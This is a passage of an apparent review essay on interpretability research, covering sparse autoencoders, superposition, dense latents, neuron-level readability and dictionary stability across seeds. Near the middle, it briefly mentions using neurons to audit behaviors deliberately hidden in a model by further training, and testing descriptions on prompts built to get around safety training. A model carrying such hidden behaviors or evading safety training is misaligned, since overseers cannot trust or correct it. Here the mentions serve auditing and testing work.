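Reconstruction error causes hedging, which is worse in small dictionaries, while the pressure toward sparsity causes absorption, which is worse in large ones. Changing the dictionary size therefore reduces one problem but worsens the other. Matryoshka autoencoders, a later design that reduces absorption, have more hedging because they contain small dictionaries.

The number of latents active at once also matters. Researchers call the average number per token L0 and usually treat it as a free choice between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value. They made artificial data from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still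 correct.

The mixtures also gave a better reconstruction. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. Researchers often compare autoencoder designs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and here that comparison would have led them to reject the correct dictionary. In a smaller test with an average of two active features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started from the correct dictionary and set L0 to 1.8, and training moved the latents away from the true features.

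Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from the similarity between latents' decoder directions, which increases when latents mix the same features. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance across more than 100 classification tasks peaked near the same L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

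But there may be no single best L0. In the first-letter study, Gemma Scope's latents did best with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, and the best value differed between letters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents in Gemma and too low for others.

All of these failures can occur without superposition. In the artificial data described here, the features were perpendicular and there were more dimensions than features. The autoencoders failed because the features depended on one another. Correlation alone did no harm in these tests if the dictionary had enough latents and the right L0. Hierarchical features, such as "elephant" and "animal", are a harder problem because absorption occurs even with one latent per feature.

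### Latents that are active on many tokens

Trained autoencoders also contain latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These dense latents are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and researchers worried that they were a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They removed the subspace spanned by an autoencoder's dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

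Most dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Unlike the opposite pairs in the toy model, each pair seems to represent a single quantity, with one latent for its positive values and the other for its negative values.

Sun and colleagues identified what several kinds of dense latents do. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Some raise or lower the probability of all tokens that begin with a certain letter. Others affect how confident the model is in its prediction. Removing the direction of one such latent changed the spread of the model's predictions, but the effect was much smaller when they held the final normalization fixed. This suggests that the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence through the normalization.

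The researchers could find no fixed meaning for a further group of latents. One pair of opposite latents seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with a latent from such a pair moved the model's continuation toward the topic that latent had matched earlier in the same text. A language model that compared the continuations with examples from other texts usually could not tell which latent they fitted. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may use these directions to keep track of the current topic, but they could not rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

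The retraining experiment is good evidence that something in the activations causes the dense latents. It does not show that each dense latent is a feature, since an autoencoder could also describe that subspace badly. The position latents are the strongest evidence against universal sparsity, because a model would plausibly need position information all the time. The toy model can accommodate a few such features by giving each its own dimension. A sparsity penalty suits them poorly because it penalizes their activation on a large share of tokens.

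### Whether the arrangement of features means anything

In June 2024, Jake Mendel argued in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, that it matters which features have similar directions. If features are independent, this should not matter as long as the overlaps are small. Mendel imagines that sparse autoencoders work perfectly and produce 100 million features, each with an accurate description in words, and asks whether someone could build an equivalent activation space from this list. According to the superposition hypothesis, they could choose almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions. But the new space would lack the circle of weekdays and the clusters of related features that researchers see when they plot decoder directions. Giving them the decoder matrix would preserve this structure but not explain it.

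Mendel thought that a new theory might add to superposition or replace it. To show how replacement could work, he imagined a space in which the distance between two sentences reflects how much their meanings differ. Sentences about boats would form one cluster and sentences about blue things another. A clustering method would find both, but they would only be side effects of how the space was organized. The latents of a sparse autoencoder might be similar side effects.

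His argument makes an exception for structure that comes from correlations between features. Prieto and colleagues show how much this exception can cover. Their small network, trained on lists of words from Wikipedia, arranged the months in a circle. When features are correlated, interference can be useful instead of harmful. The direction for "December" overlaps with the one for "Christmas", so a text that contains both words gets a stronger readout for "Christmas". If "December" appears without "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU can remove the false signal.

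They distinguish two kinds of superposition by how the network can read the features back:

- In linear superposition, a feature's direction overlaps with others, but a linear readout still recovers its value to within a set tolerance.
- In non-linear superposition, recovering the value to that tolerance requires a nonlinear step such as a ReLU.

Recovering two rare, independent features stored as an opposite pair requires a non-linear readout. The simplest linear case is two features that always have the same value x. If both are stored along one dimension with weight 0.71, the hidden value is 1.41x, and each readout is 0.71 × 1.41x = x. Each readout is exactly right even though half of it is interference from the other feature. More generally, a linear readout can recover more features than there are dimensions if the features vary in no more independent ways than there are dimensions.

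Networks are more likely to use this arrangement when they have very few dimensions or when training penalizes large weights. Filtering out interference requires directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. In the best linear solution, they add up to only the number of dimensions, which is a tenth as much for 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions.

In a version of the network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The threshold was recovery of half the variance. Most of the words that passed it therefore still needed the ReLU, as in the original toy model. Correlations could help even those words. The network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it appeared alone, but in 81% of the texts that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction.

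Correlations cannot explain every meaningful arrangement. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the relative position of two American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No two cities were correlated in the data, but the network learned a map because the task requires coordinates. A linear probe could read the coordinates of cities that were left out of the probe's training. Keeping only the directions that encode the coordinates reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions reduced it to 22%.

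These results answer part of Mendel's objection. Anyone who knew which words occur together could predict the circle of months, so explaining it does not require a new theory. But Mendel doubted that a huge table of correlations would count as an explanation, and the city map comes from what the network computes. The evidence is also limited to small networks, one of which only had to reproduce lists of words. It is still unclear how much of the geometry in a language model has the same origin.

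*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between incidental and structural interference. Interference is incidental if unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions to save space, and structural if features share dimensions because of how they are related. In the paper's example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. A sparse dictionary would list five directions without showing that they form two groups.

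Ivanov and colleagues recover the groups from the matrix F = WWᵀ, which doesn't depend on the order of the features. In the example, F stretches vectors in the triangle's plane by 3/2 and vectors along the other axis by 2. The inverses of these numbers, 2/3 and 1/2, are the dimensionalities of the two shapes. But the toy model forms the same triangles from unrelated features, and F is then the same as for "rock", "paper" and "scissors". To tell whether a group is incidental or structural, researchers also need to know when its features occur and what the network does with them.

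## Premise three: neurons are hard to read because features outnumber them

This premise combines two claims, that real models use superposition and that superposition is why so many neurons seem to have several unrelated meanings. The first could be true without the second if a model stored many features in its residual stream while each of its MLP neurons had a clear role. In 2026 several researchers argued that large language models come close to this.

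### Evidence for superposition in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for superposition with sparse probes, linear classifiers that may use only a few neurons each. If a probe with a single neuron detects a property well, the layer seems to have a dedicated neuron for it. If the probe does badly with one neuron but well with several, the property is spread over a group. The researchers tested more than 100 properties in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

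In the early layers, no single neuron reliably picked out a phrase such as "social security", because each neuron that responded to it also responded to many unrelated phrases. A handful of these neurons together did identify it, since few other phrases activated the same combination. In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed dedicated to one thing, such as French text. We would expect the early-layer result from superposition, and a language has far more common phrases than a layer has neurons. But a probe shows only that one can read the phrase from the neurons in this way, not that the model treats each phrase as a separate feature.

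Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, started from the fact that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model gets wider. They trained a version of the toy model and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how strongly training shrinks the weights. With little superposition, most of the loss came from features that the network had dropped, so how fast the loss fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network represented nearly every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. The loss also roughly halved when the width doubled, for many different distributions of feature frequency.

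They then examined four families of open language models, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The overlaps between the tokens' directions shrank roughly as 1/m, and so did the part of the loss that depends on width. This is good evidence of superposition in the residual stream, although the architecture makes some of it unavoidable. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, has about 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 5,376 dimensions in its residual stream, so the tokens' directions can't all be perpendicular. The result also isn't evidence about MLP neurons.

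### Shared neurons when there is room to spare

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, trained small networks that had more neurons than features, so every feature could have had a neuron to itself. Some neurons still ended up representing two. The weights start out random, so each feature activates many neurons weakly and one slightly more than the rest. A penalty on activations, or noise in the neurons, then strengthens each feature's largest weight and weakens the others. If two features happen to start with their largest weights on the same neuron, that neuron may end up representing both.

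Such collisions can be counted in the same way as shared birthdays. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of starting on the same one of m neurons. With 1,000 features and 4,000 neurons, we should expect about 125 pairs to share a neuron at the start, even though more than three quarters of the neurons start with no feature. Some, but not all, of these pairs stay together.

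Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity. If most polysemanticity in large models were incidental, changing how they are initialized or trained might remove it without raising the loss, and researchers would not need to assume that features outnumber neurons. Their experiments don't show how common incidental polysemanticity is in large models.

### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers moved to sparse autoencoders because they believed that even simple behavior involves too many neurons to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this belief on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with a task about grammar. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for this preference. To evaluate a set, they replaced the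 value of every unit outside it with that unit's average and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. If the intact model favors "have" by 4 points, the fully averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 3.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, averaging only the units in the circuit, which should destroy the preference.

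Neurons did much better than in earlier comparisons, which had used the output of the MLP layer after its projection back into the residual stream. The coordinates of that vector have no special status, so there was little reason to expect small circuits. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. Latents from public autoencoders still had a small advantage.

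That advantage disappeared when they changed the attribution method, which estimates how much each unit contributes. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over several steps between two inputs and is noisy in deep models. The replacement, RelP, treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed at their values for the given input, so it needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so this is fewer than one neuron in 2,000.

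Arora and colleagues also traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as the step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

Neuron circuits also have no reconstruction error, whereas a circuit of latents has to include an error term that nobody can interpret. The finding removes one reason to prefer latents, but a small circuit does not show that each of its neurons has only one meaning. In a layer full of superposition, few features are active on any one input, so the same few neurons could handle verb agreement in one sentence and something unrelated in the next.

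### The car circuit reconsidered

The best-known example of superposition came from the image classifier InceptionV1, where a car signal passes from a pure car neuron to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Nick Cammarata, who helped discover it and co-wrote *Zoom In*, called the original interpretation a mistake in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. In 2020 his group had assumed that later neurons read the car back out of the combination of dog neurons, but Cammarata now writes that nothing reads that combination. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other in print.

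He also has a new explanation for the neuron that responds to cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, he thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. Olah and colleagues looked for a shared property in 2020 and found none. It is usually possible to think of something two objects share, so the explanation needs a test. If it is right, plain V shapes should excite the neuron, and cats and cars without a visible V should not.

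The retraining experiments are stronger evidence. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original last layer were easy to interpret, but in the retrained model 99 to 100% were. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have persisted, because the number of neurons had not changed. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. One neuron in a smaller network covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds.

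The toy model can't reproduce this last result. The only similarity between its features that a network could exploit is how often they occur together, so it has nothing corresponding to a coarser concept. On the other hand, a language model has more to gain from superposition than InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and has 1,024 channels in its last layer before the classifier. A language model has to deal with far more things than that, and most of them are rare.

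Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to a related thing, and then to something related to that. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Almost any two things can be related through enough steps, but Cammarata could watch these steps happen during training. Anyone using this neuron to detect one of its meanings would still have to deal with the others.

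### Counting the jobs of a neuron

Cammarata's figures for language models count poles instead of neurons. In most recent language models, a neuron's value is a product,

value = SiLU(g) × u,

where g and u are two different weighted sums of the entries in the stream vector and SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) is a smooth relative of the ReLU. If g = 3, then SiLU(g) is about 2.86, so the neuron's value is 5.7 when u = 2 and −5.7 when u = −2. If g = −3, then SiLU(g) is about −0.14 and the value stays near zero for both. The first sum works as a gate, and the second determines the sign when the gate is open. Such a neuron can therefore be strongly active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is a pole.

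In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and the researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. By comparison, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found in 2023 that about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron, so between 65,000 and 130,000 poles remain unexplained.

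The estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata thought that about 97% of cases in the small samples he studied more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on a single score.

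*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's more detailed companion paper on its methods, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. For every token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

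They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A second model, given only the description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage was one in which the neuron fires or random text. This is a fairly easy test, since a description as broad as "American geography" would be enough to separate passages about Colorado from most random text. Simulating the neuron's value token by token is harder. The simulated values undid 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, relative to the maximum possible in the test. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

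The 73% figure applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activity is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions of them are most precise in those ranges. But many neurons in the toy model seemed to represent a single feature at their strongest activations and several at weaker ones. A test limited to strong activations therefore can't rule out superposition.

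The ablation is a better argument because it shows that the weak activations have little effect on the average loss. But an average can hide rare failures. If a model's loss is 2 per token, a 2.9% increase adds 0.058. The average would rise by the same amount if 99% of tokens were unaffected and the loss on the other 1% rose by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less likely there. Superposition should matter most for rare features, so researchers would need to check the rare tokens separately.

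inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study held the increase in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, or dense, models, by factors of between 1.4 and 6.1.

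The same study found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share it needs to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

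This shows that a single token involves a very large number of neurons, but not that individual neurons are unreadable. The 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma model come to about 4,600 per layer, compared with fewer than 300 active latents per token in the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained at one location in Claude 3 Sonnet. The latents give a shorter but less accurate description, since those dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

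### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most studies had described a neuron by the texts that activate it. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), for example, described every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B this way, and its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated metrics. But a neuron also has an output, a multiple of a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream whenever it is active.

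In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what these vectors mean. They used the J-lens, a tool that Anthropic had introduced to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much a small change in each entry of one layer changes the entries of a later one.

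One of the neurons they examined was active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic by the usual definition, but in both cases it adds "John", a name that the description by Choi and colleagues does not mention. Some neurons may therefore seem to have several meanings only because researchers have looked at their inputs and not at their outputs.

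Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, where the outputs mostly kept their meaning. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

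The 1% figure is an imperfect measure of polysemanticity. It would not count a neuron whose positive and negative poles mean unrelated things, because the neuron's activation cannot be positive and negative at once. The figure also depends on the J-lens, and Anthropic had reported a month earlier that very noisy gradients at some token positions corrupt the J-lens average.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons as ready-made tools. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that someone had hidden in a model through further training.

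Other researchers still try to split neurons into parts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) project a neuron's weights onto the model's vocabulary to score every token. For neurons with one coherent meaning, these scores have high kurtosis, with a few very large values and many close to zero. Their method, ROTATE, searches for rotations of the weights that reveal directions with this pattern, without running any text through the model. The method is useful only if the weights of many neurons still mix several meanings.

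### How other researchers responded

Cammarata's essay was widely read and drew both praise and criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field.

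Hilton's objection could hold even if every neuron had a clear meaning. Describing each neuron would not explain how 286,000 of them combine to predict one token. Cammarata partly agrees. He told *MIT Technology Review* that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Another objection concerns the texts used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions hold up on unusual inputs, since interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate unexpected behavior. The essay suggests testing them on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Such tests matter especially for Goodfire's results because a neuron's rare modes, like the one for tornadoes,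 are the easiest to miss in ordinary text.

### More neurons than dimensions

If neurons turn out to be readable, superposition does not disappear from the model. The configurations that Google publishes for Gemma 3, combined with inneratom-ai's measurements, give the following numbers:

| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 62 |
| MLP neurons per layer | 2,048 | 21,504 |
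| MLP neurons in total | 36,864 | 1,333,248 |
| Residual stream dimensions | 640 | 5,376 |
| Neurons per dimension | 58 | 248 |
| Neurons needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 |

Suppose every neuron in the larger model had its own distinct meaning. The neurons would write 1.3 million different features into a stream with 5,376 dimensions. Later layers could distinguish these features only if the stream stored them along overlapping directions, which is superposition. Perfectly readable neurons would therefore be evidence for the first half of the premise and against the second.

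This argument assumes that the neurons' meanings are distinct and that later layers use them separately, which can't be true of all of them. If the 286,000 neurons needed for a token are spread evenly over the layers, about 143,000 of them write to the stream in the first half of the model. A linear sum of their outputs in 5,376 dimensions cannot preserve 143,000 independent values. Compressed sensing could not recover them either, because it also needs more measurements than there are active entries. The stream must therefore combine the outputs of many neurons, for instance when several of them add "John". Later layers would then often read a total that no single neuron represents.

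In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) reaches a similar view by a different argument. She expects that models near full capacity will compress features in the residual stream, where the need is greatest, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and she doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. She also notes that VPD, a method Goodfire has used to break down a model's weights, finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

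Counting by poles complicates this slightly. A neuron's positive and negative poles may detect unrelated things, in which case two features share one dimension in opposite directions, like the toy model's opposite pairs, or they may stand for two values of a single feature, such as singular and plural. Cammarata's 90% doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is compatible with MLP layers that hold up to twice as many features as neurons.

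The case for learning a dictionary is stronger for the residual stream, where Cunningham et al. and Templeton et al. trained theirs, than for the MLP neurons that Bricken et al. studied, because the stream has no neurons to interpret instead and almost certainly carries more features than it has dimensions.

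## Premise four: a sparse dictionary recovers the network's own features

Even if the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions, a sparse autoencoder might not find them. Sharkey and colleagues could compare their first autoencoders with features they had made themselves, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Researchers have therefore tested this premise indirectly, for example by training the same dictionary twice or training one on an untrained network.

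### When the data determine the directions

A quantity is identifiable if the observations are compatible with only one value of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that many interpretability methods look for things that are not identifiable. Several incompatible explanations then fit the data equally well, and the one a researcher gets depends on arbitrary choices in the method.

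Sparsity can make feature directions identifiable. Suppose three features have different directions in a plane and only one is active at a time. Every activation vector then lies on one of three rays, and a plot of the vectors would show the directions. If pairs of features are sometimes active together, points also appear between the rays, but the rays remain visible. If all three features are always active and their values follow normal distributions, the points form a smooth oval cloud, and infinitely many sets of directions explain it equally well.

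Proofs that sparse coding finds the true directions assume that few features are active at once. They typically also assume that the directions don't overlap too much and that the features occur in many different combinations. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, points out that if two features always occur together, no method that relies only on reconstruction can separate them without further assumptions.

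A preference for sparse descriptions can also select the wrong directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each color and each shape, uses two latents to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses a single latent. If the color and shape directions are perpendicular and every active feature has a value of 1, the sparsity penalty is 2 for the first dictionary and 1.41 for the second. Both reconstruct every input perfectly, so training favors the nine combinations over the network's six features, even if color and shape are independent.

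Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proved that superposition itself need not prevent identification. The proof concerns functions of the form

f(x) = σ₁(v₁ · x) + σ₂(v₂ · x) + … + σₙ(vₙ · x),

where each vᵢ is a feature direction and each σᵢ describes how the output responds to that feature. There may be more features than dimensions. Someone who can choose inputs and observe the outputs, with small errors, can find every direction whose response is nonlinear, up to its sign. The proof requires that no two directions are nearly the same and that the responses don't change too abruptly. The nonlinearity is essential. If every response were linear, the output would be the dot product of x with a single combined direction, and no experiment could split that direction into its parts.

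The result doesn't cover sparse autoencoders, which only receive the activation vectors that a text happens to produce. Liu cites strong evidence that no efficient method can solve the problem in general from random samples. A language model's later layers may also respond to combinations of features, which a sum of this form cannot express. But the theorem suggests that researchers could learn more about feature directions by experimenting on a model than by only recording its activations.

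Identifiable directions are useful only if training finds them. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents as the data grow. The proof assumes, among other things, that all the best solutions share the same directions and that training reaches one of these solutions.

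*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed that training can fail badly even when the features are independent. The team made artificial activation vectors with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time. This was 32 times as many features as dimensions, whereas Sharkey and colleagues had used only twice as many. The team trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder, which keeps the k most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although their reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variance.

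In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as one would expect in real text. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, mostly the most common ones. Each of the four accounted for 71% of the variance, so this difference could not be detected from the reconstruction. The test is hard because 20 active features out of 3,200 need roughly 100 dimensions by the k log(n/k) rule from compressed sensing, and that is all the data had. But TopK's success in the first version shows that the directions can be found in data this crowded.

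### What a one-step encoder misses

An autoencoder's encoder estimates how active each feature is using only one matrix multiplication and a nonlinearity. With the three earlier directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), its estimates are perfect when only one feature is active. If the first two features are both active with the value 1, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the encoder has identified the right features but given each half its true value.

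Different weights would not solve this. For the first latent to be exact whether its feature occurs alone or with either of the others, its encoder direction must have a dot product of 1 with the first feature's direction and 0 with the other two. But the three feature directions add up to zero, so the three dot products must also add up to zero, and 1, 0 and 0 do not. An algorithm that searches for the nonnegative values with the smallest sum that reconstruct the input gets the correct values of 1, 1 and 0.

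According to Shi and colleagues, a linear map that reads back every combination of k active features needs nearly k² dimensions, whereas sparse optimization can succeed with about k, up to a logarithmic factor. Finding only which features are active, and only for typical combinations, is easier than recovering their exact values for every combination. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues prove in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) that a single step with a ReLU can do this easier task with high probability if the directions overlap little and cover the space evenly. For n features in d dimensions, the average number of active features can be on the order of d/log n. With 74,000 features in 2,300 dimensions, d/log n is about 200, although the theorem only fixes the limit up to a constant. The theorem also assumes that the encoder already has the true directions.

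A dictionary could thus contain the right directions and still report the wrong values, although the model's own layers have much the same limitation.

### Different seeds, different latents

A number called the seed determines an autoencoder's random initial weights. The seed has nothing to do with the language model, so a dictionary of the model's own features should not depend on it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

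Paulo and Belrose matched the latents in the two dictionaries one to one so that the total similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a dictionary with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

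Chance cannot explain the latents that did match, so something in the activations must have led both runs to the same directions. The layer's output has 768 dimensions, and the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random ones would usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. Many of the latents without a close match are also easy to interpret, which makes them harder to dismiss. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. On average, though, latents that appeared in more of the dictionaries were easier to interpret.

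*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with different random seeds on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less than half as often and tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. The researchers then compared removing a number of stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the difference in activity. Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

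They also argue that the unstable latents reflect something real, because the activations contain lower-dimensional regions that each run divides up differently. In an artificial test, they placed 80 features in general positions in 32 dimensions and 20 more within a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the first group in nearly every run, but latents for the second group reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the space spanned by one run's unstable latents was a good approximation of the space spanned by another's. This is fairly weak agreement, however, because the effective dimension of that space was still around 60% of the whole.

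Longer training makes the learned latents more consistent, up to a point. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion. In one design, the share of matching latents rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction quality came close to the reference's much earlier. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share leveled off at about 8%.

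Stability also depends on the autoencoder's design. With the older L1 penalty, 81% of the latents in GPT-2 were stable and 0.3% were unstable. But at about the same sparsity, these dictionaries accounted for 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. More reproducible latents are also not necessarily more correct. Absorption, for instance, lowers the sparsity penalty regardless of the seed, so every run could learn the same distorted latent.

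### Larger dictionaries

If small dictionaries contained general features and large ones only divided them more finely, researchers could treat size as a choice of resolution. Leask and colleagues tested this with a method they call stitching. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction changed. If it improved, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If it got worse, the latent duplicated information the smaller dictionary already contained.

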